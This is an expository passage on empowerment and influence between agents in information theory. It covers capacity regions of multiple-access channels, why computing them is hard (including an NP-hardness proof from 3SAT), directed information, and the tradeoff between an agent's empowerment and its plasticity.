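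Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, also got aligned groups, but from agents that maximise the entropy of their future paths. The alignment broke down with enough noise in either the agents' headings or their predictions of where the others would go.

In the oldest of these simulations, from *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv first placed two agents on a small grid where they could block each other. Information about the other's position raised an agent's empowerment, but only if their bodies were large enough to collide. They then had varying numbers of agents move randomly on a grid, with sensors that reported how crowded the surrounding cells were. Empowerment was highest at a medium density, because an agent with no one nearby gets the same reading wherever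 it steps and an agent in a packed crowd can't move.

In their third experiment, 1,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid moved towards the sensor readings that had been associated with the highest empowerment so far. These associations shifted as the crowd changed, and so did the agents' behaviour. Dense clusters formed, some ringed by other agents, and other patterns pulsed between high and low density. These structures raised empowerment for a time and then dissolved. The gains were small in absolute terms, since average empowerment never exceeded 0.007 bits. Still, neighbours could raise an agent's empowerment, much as the movable box did on the open grid.

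### Where the approximations matter

The linear approximation is good only for small actions. It gives a one-metre pendulum that starts 3 degrees from upright an angle of 88 degrees from upright after 1.3 seconds, and by then the approximation no longer describes the real motion well. It can also miss interference altogether. In the earlier corridor example, two agents that stand a tile apart and do nothing never touch. A small change in one agent's action doesn't affect the other, so F(A,B) is zero, even though the two could collide if both moved.

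The power budgets are assumptions too. Shah and colleagues list them among the settings a designer can vary, along with the sensor and the planning period. Suppose A and B affect each angle equally, the sensor noise is 1 and each agent's budget is 15. Each then has 0.48 bits of empowerment, as in the two rooms at the same settings. If the designer doubles B's budget, A's empowerment drops to 0.28 bits and B's rises to 0.76, although the pendulums haven't changed. A motor's maximum torque doesn't determine the budget, because the budget limits the variance of small hypothetical actions over the whole period, not the largest action at any moment.

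The agents' assumptions about one another are also inconsistent. Each agent scores states as if the others will act at random with full power, but chooses its action as if they will do nothing. For the pendulums, the second assumption covers only one step of 0.01 seconds, so each error is small. But two agents can each head for a state that would be good only if the other kept still, and the method gives them no way to agree on an alternative.

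### One point instead of a region

For each state, the method gives one empowerment value per agent. A capacity region would also include combinations in which one agent holds back to help the other. With 130 torques and only two final angles, A can usually move its own angle while leaving B's final angle as it was. Doing so leaves A with a fraction 1 − c² of its signal power, where c is the correlation between the torque pattern with which A best moves its own angle and the one with which it best moves B's. When c² is one half, A loses at most half a bit, while B's channel becomes as clear as if A did nothing. If both agents did this under strong interference, both would gain. But a selfish agent has no reason to do it alone, so the equilibrium excludes such combinations.

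Even the full region would describe only one state of the world at a time. It would show how much noise the strong pendulum adds to the weak one's sensor, but not how much the weak one loses by being stuck near the bottom, where its torques have little effect. In the formula above, noise from the other agent enters through g, while the pendulum's position changes f. In these experiments, an agent dominates or helps another largely by moving it to a place where f is smaller or larger. Capturing that with capacity regions would require a region for every state and an account of which states each agent can force on the other.

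## A logic puzzle turned into a channel: how hard the region is to compute

Describing a changing world with capacity regions would require a separate region for every state, so the time needed to compute each one matters. A formula or a short search was enough for the small channels so far. In general, the calculation is easy for one agent, but nobody has a fast method once a second independent agent is added.

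### One agent: any uphill path leads to the top

One agent's capacity is the largest value of I(A;R) over all distributions p(a) of its actions. Mutual information is a concave function of p(a), which means that its value at the average of two distributions is at least the average of its values at each. Since the average of two distributions is also a distribution, any local maximum is a global maximum.

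Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard algorithm in 1972. It starts from any distribution that gives every action some probability, and computes for each action

D(a) = Σ p(r|a) · log₂ [p(r|a) / p(r)], summed over the results r,

where p(r) is the overall probability of r under the current distribution. D(a) is large if the results of a differ a lot from what usually happens, and I(A;R) is the average of D(a). The algorithm then shifts probability towards the distinctive actions:

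new p(a) = p(a)·2^D(a) / Σ p(a′)·2^D(a′), summed over all actions a′.

In the dead end of the maze, four of the five actions leave the agent where it is and one leads out. If each action starts with probability 0.2, the agent stays put with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. The factor 2^D(a) is then 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each of the four useless actions and 1/0.2 = 5 for the way out. Multiplying these factors by 0.2 gives four weights of 0.25 and one of 1, which add up to 2. Dividing by this total gives the way out a probability of ½, which raises the mutual information from 0.72 bits to the full 1 bit after one round.

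One round is always enough in a deterministic world, because it makes all reachable results equally likely. Noise slows the algorithm down. Suppose a lamp's "off" button always works but its "on" button works only half the time. Choosing both buttons equally often gives 0.311 bits, and the first round raises this to 0.317, while the capacity is 0.322. The largest D(a) is never below the capacity, so it tells the user at most how much further the value can rise. Leditzky and colleagues cite a worst-case number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions and in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

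The same algorithm computes both A's empowerment when B's habits are fixed and the coordinated capacity, which treats the two agents as one sender.

### Two agents: where the search can get stuck

The uncoordinated capacity is harder to compute. The mutual information I(A,B;R) is still concave in the joint distribution of the two agents' actions, but the agents must act independently, so the probability of each pair of actions has to be the product p(a)·p(b). An average of two such distributions may not have this form. In the vote on the door, two agents that always vote to open are independent, and so are two that always vote to close. Mixing the two cases half and half gives votes that vary but always match, which independent agents cannot produce.

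Calvo, Palomar and colleagues (2010), in *On the Computation of the Capacity Region of the Discrete MAC*, showed that the region is hard to compute only because the agents must choose their actions independently. They put the joint probabilities in a table with a row for each of A's actions and a column for each of B's. Independence means the table has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Without this condition, the whole region would be as easy to compute as a single agent's capacity. One would choose a weight θ between 0 and 1, find the pair of rates (x, y) that maximises θx + (1 − θ)y, and trace the boundary by varying θ.

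It is tempting to keep the condition and take turns, improving A's distribution with B's fixed and then B's with A's fixed. Calvo and colleagues tried this in simulations and found the results unacceptable. A channel from Bühler and Wunder (2009), in *On Capacity Computation for the Two-User Binary Multiple-Access Channel*, shows what can go wrong. Each agent has two actions, and together they set the probability that a lamp comes on:

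| | B takes action 1 | B takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes action 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| A takes action 2 | 0.001 | 0.625 |

The best total is 0.464 bits, reached when B always takes action 1 and A does all the signalling. There is a second peak at 0.424 bits, where A always takes action 2 and B does all the signalling. Neither agent can raise the total from there by changing only its own behaviour, so a search that adjusts one agent at a time stays at this peak if it reaches it. The resulting total is only 0.04 bits too low, but all of it comes from B instead of A.

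Gaussian multiple-access channels don't have this problem, which is why iterative water-filling could find their largest total. For channels with finitely many actions, Rezaeian and Grant (2004), in *Computation of total capacity for discrete memoryless multiple-access channels*, generalised the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to the uncoordinated capacity. Their method tests for optimality with the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold, roughly, when no small change in either agent's distribution would help. Watanabe and Kamoi, in *A Formulation of the Channel Capacity of Multiple-Access Channel*, claimed a test that is both necessary and sufficient, using channels on which no agent has more actions than there are results. Bühler and Wunder's lamp is such a channel, yet the Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold at both of its peaks and at a saddle point between them. Bühler and Wunder concluded that the generalised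 algorithm is partially incorrect.

This affects the survey in which Capdepuy and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1.5 million small channels. Wherever the algorithm stopped at a lower peak, it underestimated the uncoordinated capacity and overestimated the gain from coordination. Their finding that coordination never more than doubled the capacity still holds, since the true ratios can only be lower. Some of the cases in which the gain seemed to exceed the amount of coordination may be artefacts, but the adder isn't one of them, because direct arithmetic confirms its figures.

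### Turning a formula into a channel

A cleverer search could avoid the lower peak on Bühler and Wunder's channel, but Leditzky and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can work on every channel unless P equals NP. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

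The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A formula consists of m clauses about n true-or-false variables. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Johan Håstad had turned this puzzle into a game for two players, A and B, who cannot talk to each other. A referee gives A a clause and gives B one of the clause's three variables. A chooses values for all three variables, and B chooses a value for the one it was given. They win if A's values satisfy the clause and both players chose the same value for B's variable.

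If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the players can memorise it and win every time. If there is none, they must sometimes lose. Randomising doesn't help them, so suppose B has a fixed answer for each variable. These answers form an assignment that violates at least one clause. When A receives that clause, its answer has to differ from B's on at least one variable, and they lose if B is asked about that variable.

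Leditzky and colleagues turned the game into a channel with no referee. Each agent picks both a question and an answer as its action. If the two actions would win the game, the result R is the pair of questions the agents picked. If they would lose, R is a pair of questions chosen at random. Because the agents pick independently, A's clause might not contain B's variable, and then they win automatically.

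Let d = m·n be the number of question pairs. After a win, R leaves no uncertainty, and after a loss it has log₂ d bits of pure noise. Therefore

I(A,B;R) = H(R) − (probability of losing) · log₂ d.

This can equal log₂ d only if every question pair is equally likely and the agents never lose, which requires an assignment that satisfies the formula. So A can send log₂ m bits and B log₂ n bits at the same time if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

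A formula with three variables shows the difference. Eight clauses cover every combination of "true" and "false", and any assignment violates exactly one of them. The agents therefore lose on at least one of the 8 × 3 = 24 question pairs, and their total stays below 4.53 bits, short of the full log₂ 24 = 4.58. If one clause is removed, the formula has a solution, and the agents can reach the full log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits for the remaining 21 pairs.

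### How large the gap is

A computer works with limited precision, so the proof also has to show that formulas without a solution miss the full rates by a noticeable amount. The agents might try to hide the difference by rarely asking the questions on which they would lose. But then the questions are no longer equally likely, and H(R) falls. Leditzky and colleagues calculated how much the agents must lose one way or the other:

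1. They use formulas in which every variable appears in exactly five clauses. By the PCP theorem, a central result on the difficulty of approximation, it is NP-hard even to tell formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction g of the clauses.
2. On formulas of the second kind, the agents lose at least one in three of the question pairs for each violated clause, which is a fraction g/3 of the pairs that belong together.
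3. Of the m·n pairs, 3m belong together, a share of 3/n. If all pairs are equally likely, the agents therefore lose with probability at least g/n.
4. To lose much less often, they have to move away from equally likely questions. An inequality between relative entropies limits how far they can move while keeping H(R) high. For large n, the total ends up at least g/n³ bits below the maximum.

Deciding whether a rate pair lies in the capacity region is therefore NP-hard if the permitted error shrinks like 1/n³, where n is the number of variables. Each agent's number of actions grows in proportion to n.

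*On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) later proved a wider gap. On channels built from games, the total is at most log₂(d − 1 + d^(−k)) bits, where k is the smallest number of question pairs the agents can lose, on average, when all pairs are equally likely. This bound gives the 4.53 bits in the small case. When a formula has no solution, k is at least 1 and the total falls short by about 1.44/d bits. For the formulas above, the bound gives a gap of order 1/n² instead of 1/n³. The proof also works without the PCP theorem, because a single lost question pair is enough.

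The region is hard to compute only when the agents act independently and both want their full rates at once. A single controller for both agents could win on every question pair, because any one clause is easy to satisfy, so the coordinated capacity is log₂ d for every formula. A's empowerment is also easy to compute once B's habits are known. But R shows only the questions, and how freely both agents can choose them depends on whether a consistent set of answers exists. Computing exactly how much the two can control at once therefore requires solving the puzzle.

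### What remains possible

The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case at high precision. With 90 variables and 150 clauses, the gap is about a ten-thousandth of a bit in a total of 13.7 bits. Determining whether a robot leaves a person with 1 bit or 3 bits of control doesn't require such precision, and the proof doesn't rule out a fast method that is accurate to a tenth of a bit.

Seshadri and colleagues found a method that, for a fixed precision, runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If the number of possible results is also fixed, the time is polynomial. But the guarantee is of little practical use, because for 20 results and an error of 0.15 nats (0.22 bits), the exponent in their bound is in the tens of thousands.

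Leditzky and colleagues point out that every general method for computing the region to high precision needs exponential time if the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT, is true. In that case, trying a fine grid of independent distributions is not far from the best possible method.

Some small cases are easy. Suppose A has two actions and one of them makes B's action irrelevant, as if A could cover the lamp's switch. For these channels, Bühler and Wunder proved that the interior of the search area contains at most one candidate for the optimum, provided B's rate counts at least as much as A's. A one-dimensional search finds any such candidate, leaving only single-agent problems to solve. They found numerical evidence that all channels with two actions per agent and two results have at most one such candidate, but couldn't prove it.

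### Longer plans, memory and feedback

So far, each agent has had a short list of actions, but in an empowerment calculation over several steps, the inputs are whole action sequences. With 5 actions and 10 steps, each agent has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences, and two agents have about 9.5 × 10¹³ pairs. Filling in the channel's table would take too long, even before searching for the best distributions.

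This table can be made smaller by merging sequences that have the same effect. On the open grid, the 9.8 million sequences lead to only 221 cells. If two agents are too far apart to meet, sequences with the same destination are interchangeable, so the calculation needs only 221 × 221 = 48,841 pairs of destinations instead of all pairs of sequences. Once the agents can collide, two sequences that end in the same cell may have different effects along the way, so fewer of them can be merged.

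If agents can respond to what they sense, the list of plans grows much faster, because each plan must specify an action for every history of readings. With only two possible readings after each action, a ten-step plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decisions, so there are 5¹⁰²³ plans, a number with more than 700 digits. Methods based on directed information avoid listing the plans by choosing a distribution for each decision in turn, but the number of histories still doubles at every step.

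These calculations are finite, however long they take, but there may be no finite calculation for the long-run capacity of a channel with memory. Its formula is a limit over longer and longer blocks, and there may be no way to tell how close a given block length comes to that limit. David Elkouss and David Pérez-García proved in 2018 that no algorithm can compute this capacity to within a fifth of a bit for every channel with memory, even with a single sender. Their result doesn't apply to empowerment over a fixed number of steps, which involves no limit, but it does apply to the capacity region of two agents that act in the same world indefinitely.

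The problem with memory doesn't arise if the world's state is drawn afresh at each step. *On the Capacity of Memoryless Finite-State Multiple-Access Channels With Asymmetric State Information* (Como and Yüksel, 2011) gives a single-step formula for the region in that case, even when each sender sees only part of the state, as long as the receiver sees all of it. Agents that move or build things don't fit this model, because their actions change the next state. Agents with separate sensors lack a computable formula even without memory.

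Leditzky and colleagues found another problem that no algorithm can solve, for agents that share entangled quantum particles. Entanglement doesn't let the agents send each other messages, but it can help them give matching answers. In the magic square game, A fills in a row of a three-by-three grid with bits and B fills in a column. A's bits must have an even sum, B's an odd sum, and they must agree on the shared cell. Without entanglement, the agents win at most eight times in nine, and the corresponding channel carries at most 3.02 bits. Entangled agents can always win and reach log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. For games based on systems of linear equations, it is undecidable whether entangled agents can reach the full rates, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system.

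### Bounds from above and below

If the exact region is too hard to compute, one can try to find inner and outer bounds for it. Calvo and colleagues get the outer bound by dropping the rank-one condition, which lets the agents correlate their actions. For an inner bound, they take the best correlated distribution, keep how often each agent uses each action, and treat the agents' choices as independent.

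On the adder, the outer bound on the total is the coordinated capacity of 1.585 bits. In the symmetric version of the correlated solution, each agent places its weight half the time. Agents that do this independently reach the true uncoordinated capacity of 1.5 bits. Calvo and colleagues proved that their inner bound gives the exact region for every deterministic channel with two actions per agent. A second method generates many independent distributions around the correlated one and keeps the best. In their examples, both methods did as well as an exhaustive search.

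On other channels the bounds are far apart. In the vote on 32 doors, correlated agents get 5 bits by using every door equally often. Independent agents that do the same rarely agree and get 0.16 bits. The maximum for independent agents is between 1.33 bits, which the two-door strategy achieves, and the upper bound of 2.1 bits.

Seshadri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the signalling game, in which each player has to guess the other's question. This game is another form of the vote on doors. Each agent names a pair of questions, and they win if both name the same pair. Seshadri and colleagues state that the uncoordinated capacity falls to zero as the number of questions grows. This can't be right, because one agent can always name the same pair while the other chooses between matching it and causing noise, which gives nearly 1 bit when there are many pairs. Their main conclusion,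 that the outer bound can be wrong by any amount, still holds, as it does for the vote on doors.

Their own algorithm finds the highest total to within a permitted error. It relies on the fact that a small change in B's distribution can change the total only slightly. The algorithm computes A's best response to a few of B's distributions, works out how high the total could rise between them, and next tries the distribution where it could be highest. It stops when the highest possible total is within the permitted error of the best one found. If B has only two actions, its distributions lie on a line and the search is fast. If B has more, the algorithm searches along a long curve that passes close to every possible distribution.

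On a random channel where A had 10 actions, B had 2 and there were 20 results, this took 0.34 seconds on one core of a personal computer, with an error of at most 0.15 nats. When B had 3 actions, it took 1.72 minutes, about 300 times as long. In the first case the answer was about 0.19 nats, so the permitted error was nearly as large as the answer.

Another way to get an upper limit is to give the agents a weaker form of help than full coordination. Fawzi and Fermé (2022), in *Multiple-Access Channel Coding with Non-Signaling Correlations*, express the best code for a given number of messages as an optimisation over the two encoders and the decoder. They allow any correlations that don't carry a message from one party to another. These include all the correlations entanglement can produce, and others, but allowing them turns the search for the best code into a linear programme, which computers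 solve efficiently. On the adder, agents with this help can send at least 1.54 bits, compared with 1.5 for independent agents and 1.585 for fully coordinated ones. Any upper limit on what agents can do with this help also holds for independent agents, because agents who have the help can ignore it.

### Estimating empowerment from samples

In a large world, even the channel's probabilities may be unknown, and researchers estimate a single agent's empowerment from experience. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced one widely used approach in 2015. They train a neural network to guess the action from its result. If q(a|r) is the probability that the network gives to the true action, then

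I(A;R) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(a|r).

The two sides are equal only if the network's probabilities are exactly right. For the lamp that reverses one command in ten, a network that assigns 90 per cent probability to its guess gives the correct 0.53 bits. A network that makes the same guesses but assigns them 70 per cent probability gives 0.36 bits. The method also has to search for the best distribution of actions, and the estimate is lower still if the search doesn't find it.

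Counting how often each action and result occur together tends instead to overestimate influence, because chance patterns in a small sample look like influence. Suppose an agent has five actions that have no effect on which of five equally likely results occurs. After 100 trials, the estimate from these counts will average about 0.12 bits, although the true influence is zero.

These errors matter more for a tradeoff than for a single value. The harm that B does to A is estimated as the difference between two lower bounds, which can be larger or smaller than the true difference. For example, if the network predicts A's actions less accurately when B acts more freely, the method will count the added prediction error as harm done by B.

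Estimating each agent's empowerment separately also gives a pair of numbers that may lie outside the capacity region, as it did for the two people who leave the staircase switches alone. It is safer to keep both agents' habits fixed and independent, and train one network to predict A's action from R and B's action, another to predict B's from R and A's, and a third to predict both from R alone. With enough data, these networks give lower limits on the three terms in the region's formula, and therefore a set of rate pairs inside the region, though how much of the region lies beyond that set remains unknown.

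## Two agents that observe only each other

In the cases so far, something stood between the agents, such as a lamp, a corridor or the air of two rooms. Suppose now that Alice and Bob observe only each other's actions, and observe them perfectly. Alice can then change what she will observe only by changing what Bob does, so her control depends on how much he responds to her. Bob's control depends on her responses in the same way.

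### Information with a direction

Mutual information can't separate these two influences, because it has the same value whether Bob copies Alice or Alice copies Bob. Directed information, which James Massey defined in its present form in 1990, counts only influence that runs forward in time. If Alice acts first in each of n rounds and Bob then answers, the directed information from Alice to Bob is

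I(A₁…Aₙ → B₁…Bₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Bᵢ | B₁…Bᵢ₋₁), summed over the rounds i.

Each term measures how much Alice's actions so far reveal about Bob's next action to someone who already knows Bob's earlier ones. The terms from Bob to Alice are I(B₁…Bᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), because Alice has seen only Bob's actions from earlier rounds.

A two-round example shows how this works. In round 1, Alice shows the result of a fair coin flip, and Bob copies it but makes a mistake one time in ten. In round 2, Alice repeats whatever Bob showed, and Bob flips a coin of his own.

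- From Alice to Bob: her flip gives 0.53 bits about his first action, as with the lamp that reversed one command in ten. His second action has nothing to do with her. The total is 0.53 bits.
- From Bob to Alice: someone who knows Alice's first flip is still uncertain by 0.47 bits about what Bob showed, and Alice's second action reveals it. The total is 0.47 bits.

The mutual information between Alice's two actions and Bob's two actions is exactly 1 bit. This is Massey's conservation law: the two directed informations always add up to the mutual information between the full sequences. For two rounds, the proof consists of splitting the mutual information into steps:

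I(A₁,A₂; B₁,B₂) = I(A₁;B₁) + I(B₁;A₂|A₁) + I(A₁,A₂;B₂|B₁).

The middle term is Bob's influence on Alice, and the other two are Alice's influence on Bob. Longer exchanges split in the same way.

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all the influence runs one way. One party produces random bits and the other repeats each bit a step later. Over n steps the mutual information is n − 1 bits, all flowing from the first party to the second. If both parties act at the same moment, the law needs a third term for the information their actions share. This term is zero for agents that decide separately and share no outside signal.

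An outside signal would also make directed information a poor measure of influence. If Alice and Bob followed the same radio programme and Bob's radio lagged slightly, Alice's actions would predict Bob's without affecting them. This problem doesn't arise when the two agents observe only each other.

Hans Marko, whose work in the 1960s and 1970s inspired Massey, had such pairs in mind. He divided the unpredictability of each agent's next action into the part that the other's past explains and the remainder, which he called free information. In the example, Bob's first action contains 0.53 bits that come from Alice and 0.47 bits of free information.

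Mayer (1971), in *Gruppenverhalten von Totenkopfaffen unter besonderer Berücksichtigung der Kommunikationstheorie*, used Marko's theory to study squirrel monkeys and found two typical strategies for exercising dominance while one animal was taking over from another. According to Tsur and colleagues, Marko's own analysis of two monkeys distinguishes a "dictator" from a "hero". A dictator produces more free information than its partner and influences it more. In the hero pattern, both animals produce about the same amount of free information, but one still has more influence.

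### Empowerment for an agent that can respond

In the original definition of empowerment, the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Capdepuy calls this open-loop use of the channel and extends the definition to closed-loop use, in which each action may depend on what the agent has sensed since it started. Empowerment is then the largest directed information from actions to sensor readings, over all rules for choosing the next action from the history so far.

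A card game shows why the definition has to change. Bob names red or black at random. Alice then plays one of four cards, a high and a low card of each colour. If her card has the colour Bob named, he correctly says whether it is high or low. Otherwise he says "high" or "low" at random.

If Alice has to choose her card before Bob speaks, she gets the colour right half the time, and her empowerment is 0.5 bits. If she can listen first, she always plays the right colour and decides Bob's answer, so her empowerment is 1 bit. But the mutual information between her card and Bob's two statements is 2 bits, because the statements together identify the card exactly. One of those bits is the colour, which Bob chose and Alice followed. Directed information excludes this bit, which mutual information would count towards her empowerment.

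Capdepuy also distinguishes channels whose output is only the last sensor reading from channels whose output includes every reading along the way. The choice affects empowerment even without feedback. On the open grid, two-step empowerment rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits if the sensor also reports the position after the first step, because each of the 25 action sequences then produces a different pair of readings.

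### One agent's empowerment is the other's plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, the reverse of the direction used for empowerment. Plasticity measures how much what the agent observes changes what it does. An agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing or acts at random without regard to what it observes.

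In this model, an agent is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next observation. The two definitions differ only in the names of the symbols, so the environment can be treated as a second agent. Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity are therefore the same quantity, the directed information from her actions to his. The proof consists almost entirely of renaming symbols, but it implies that no agent can influence a partner that ignores it.

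The paper's example is poker. The more chips Alice has, the more different bets she can make, so the more empowered she is and the more plastic Bob can be. With 3 chips she can bet 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each bet can convey at most 2 bits, and with 15 chips it can convey at most 4. But if Bob can only call or fold, her bet can have at most 1 bit of influence on his reply, however many chips she has, and it has none if he folds every hand.

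Abel and colleagues also discuss an odd result of the definition of plasticity: every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because the agent's own actions fully determine what the environment does. Someone who changes their whole life after reading a fixed textbook would have zero plasticity, unless the book is treated as a random choice among several. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on an agent's memory or internal state instead. An agent that can't remember its whole history may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable.

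### The bound on the sum

Abel and colleagues then ask how much empowerment and plasticity one agent can have together. For Alice, these are her influence on Bob and his influence on her. By the conservation law, the two add up to the mutual information between their sequences of actions. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, and the entropy of n actions with k options each is at most n·log₂ k. Therefore

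Alice's empowerment + Alice's plasticity ≤ n·log₂ k,

where k is the smaller of the two agents' numbers of options. With two options each, the limit is 1 bit per round. The theorem also covers intervals that start later or differ in length, for which Abel and colleagues generalise directed information by conditioning on everything that happened before. As printed, it gives an interval from a to b the length b − a, although both ends belong to it. This is one symbol too few, and for a single round it would make the limit zero, even though Bob can copy one coin flip in that round.

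Marko's free information helps to explain the limit. Bob can influence Alice only through the part of his action that he originates, because an exact copy of her own action gives her no new information. His action has a limited number of bits, so the more of them Alice determines, the fewer he has left to influence her with.

The bound limits the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity, but it doesn't imply that the agent loses a bit of one for each bit it gains of the other. In the card game, an Alice who chooses blindly has 0.5 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. When she listens to Bob first, her empowerment and plasticity both rise to 1 bit, and their sum reaches the ceiling of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Abel and colleagues write that an agent's plasticity strictly determines which levels of empowerment it can achieve, but their theorem only gives an upper limit.

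A mouse in a row of n + 1 rooms, numbered from 0, illustrates the tension. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, the lever sets the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip does. The mouse therefore has no control over the light in the leftmost room and full control in the rightmost one.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the mouse sets the lever to "on" or "off" at every step. In the middle room, the light then matches the lever three times in four. The mouse can have at most 0.19 bits of influence on the light per step, and the remaining 0.81 bits are surprises to which it can respond. These two limits add up to 1 bit in every room:

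| Chance that the light obeys the lever | Most empowerment (bits per step) | Most plasticity (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The room limits how much empowerment and plasticity the mouse can have, but the actual amounts depend on how the mouse behaves. In the middle room, a mouse that sets the lever by flipping a coin has 0.19 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. One that sets the lever to match the light it has just seen has 0.81 bits of plasticity and, after the first step, no empowerment. A mouse that never touches the lever has neither. Abel and colleagues describe the leftmost room as the one where the mouse receives the most new information, but this information contributes to plasticity only if the mouse acts on it.

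### Shannon's two-way channel

In *Two-Way Communication Channels*, Shannon (1961) asked which pairs of rates two parties can reach at the same time when they signal to each other. His simplest example is a noiseless link that carries one bit per second each way. Both parties can send at the full rate at once, so the capacity region is a square with sides of 1 bit. With the same two symbols each, the bound from 2025 limits the sum of their influences on each other to 1 bit per round, so the region it allows is a triangle.

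The region can be a square even without separate wires. In another of Shannon's examples, both parties see only the XOR of their two inputs, as if each had a switch for the same staircase lamp. Each party knows whether it flicked its own switch, so it can work out whether the other did, and both can send a full bit at every step. An outside receiver that sees only the lamp doesn't know either input, which is why the region in that case was a triangle.

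Other two-way channels do force a tradeoff. Shannon describes one that works like a pair of push-to-talk radios, where each party can receive only while it isn't sending. The best they can do is take turns, so the region is a triangle. In a milder case, Bob's symbols always reach Alice, but hers reach him only while he sends a 0. If he sends a 0 half the time, she can send 0.5 bits per step and he can send 1. If he sends a 0 nine times in ten, she can send 0.9 bits and he can send 0.47.

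For the general case, Shannon found an inner bound by letting the parties choose their inputs independently and an outer bound by letting the inputs be correlated. The bounds agree on many symmetric channels but differ on a channel David Blackwell proposed, in which both parties receive a 1 only if both send a 1. Tsur and colleagues note that directed information is fundamental to describing the two-way region, but nobody has found a formula that makes the region computable for every channel.

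To see why a noiseless link gives a square in one theory and a triangle in the other, suppose Alice and Bob each send the other one bit per round, in four different ways. The figures are per-round averages over a long exchange, and "new bits" are bits the receiver could not have predicted.

| What they do | New bits Bob receives | New bits Alice receives | Alice's influence on Bob | Bob's influence on Alice |
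|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flip coins | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice flips coins, Bob copies her | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob flips coins, Alice copies him | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In alternate rounds, both flip coins and then repeat each other's last flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When Alice and Bob both flip coins, they are at the corner of Shannon's square. Each receives everything the other sends, but neither acts differently because of it. When Bob copies Alice, she has full influence over him, but he has no message of his own to send, so she learns nothing from watching him. The two agents' new bits can add up to 2, but their influences on each other never add up to more than 1.

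Shannon's region and the 2025 bound are both correct for the same link because they limit different quantities. Shannon's region limits how much information Alice can get to Bob's receiver, whereas the 2025 bound limits how much of her information can affect his behaviour. The corner of the square, where both parties send at their maximum rate, requires that neither party's transmissions respond to the other's, since a bit that Bob uses to repeat Alice can't carry his own message.

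A capacity region therefore doesn't measure how far two agents can steer each other. Two agents can achieve a rate of (1, 1) even if neither responds to what the other sends. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. Two coin flippers have neither, even when they use the link perfectly.

### Influence that arrives later

The bits Bob receives may still change what he does afterwards. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a coin every round for ten rounds and record the other's flips, then repeat those flips over the next ten rounds. Alice's first ten actions then have 10 bits of influence on Bob's last ten, and his first ten have 10 bits of influence on her last ten. Each has as much influence as ten binary actions can have, and the sum is 20 bits.

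This doesn't violate the bound, because the two influences cover different pairs of intervals. The bound compares Alice's influence on Bob with his influence on her over the same pair. For her first ten actions and his last ten, her influence is 10 bits and his is zero, because his actions come too late to affect hers. Over all twenty rounds for both, the limit is 20 bits, and Alice and Bob have 10 bits each.

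Abel and colleagues conclude that the tension may weaken as the intervals change, and that an agent may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. For example, a person can listen in the morning and give orders in the afternoon. The limit applies to the whole day, but it covers everything the person could do in that time, and few people use all their behaviour to respond or to influence. Two people who each choose among 1,000 words per turn have a joint limit of about 10 bits per turn. If each word has 2 bits of influence on the reply, either person could have more influence without the other having less.

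### What happens when an agent maximises plasticity

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) tested what an agent does if plasticity is its only aim. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here the reward at each step is I(S′;A′|S,A), the information that the new state S′ gives about the next action A′ when the previous state and action are known. An agent earns it by reacting differently to different surprises. The reward accounts for only one previous step, so it only approximates the directed information.

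In one experiment, the agent could cross a bridge into either of two rooms. It could move freely in one room, but in the other every action sent it to a random place in that room. The agent headed for the random room, where it had the most surprises to respond to and no control over where it went. In a smaller world with two states and two actions, the agent also ended with high plasticity and zero empowerment.

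The zero is less informative than it looks. Lucas and Precup prove that a plasticity-maximising agent never needs to randomise, so it can choose its actions by a fixed rule from what it has observed. Such actions add no information beyond those observations, so their directed information to later observations is zero in any world. A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees has zero empowerment by this measure, and so does the agent in the experiment while it steers itself across the bridge.

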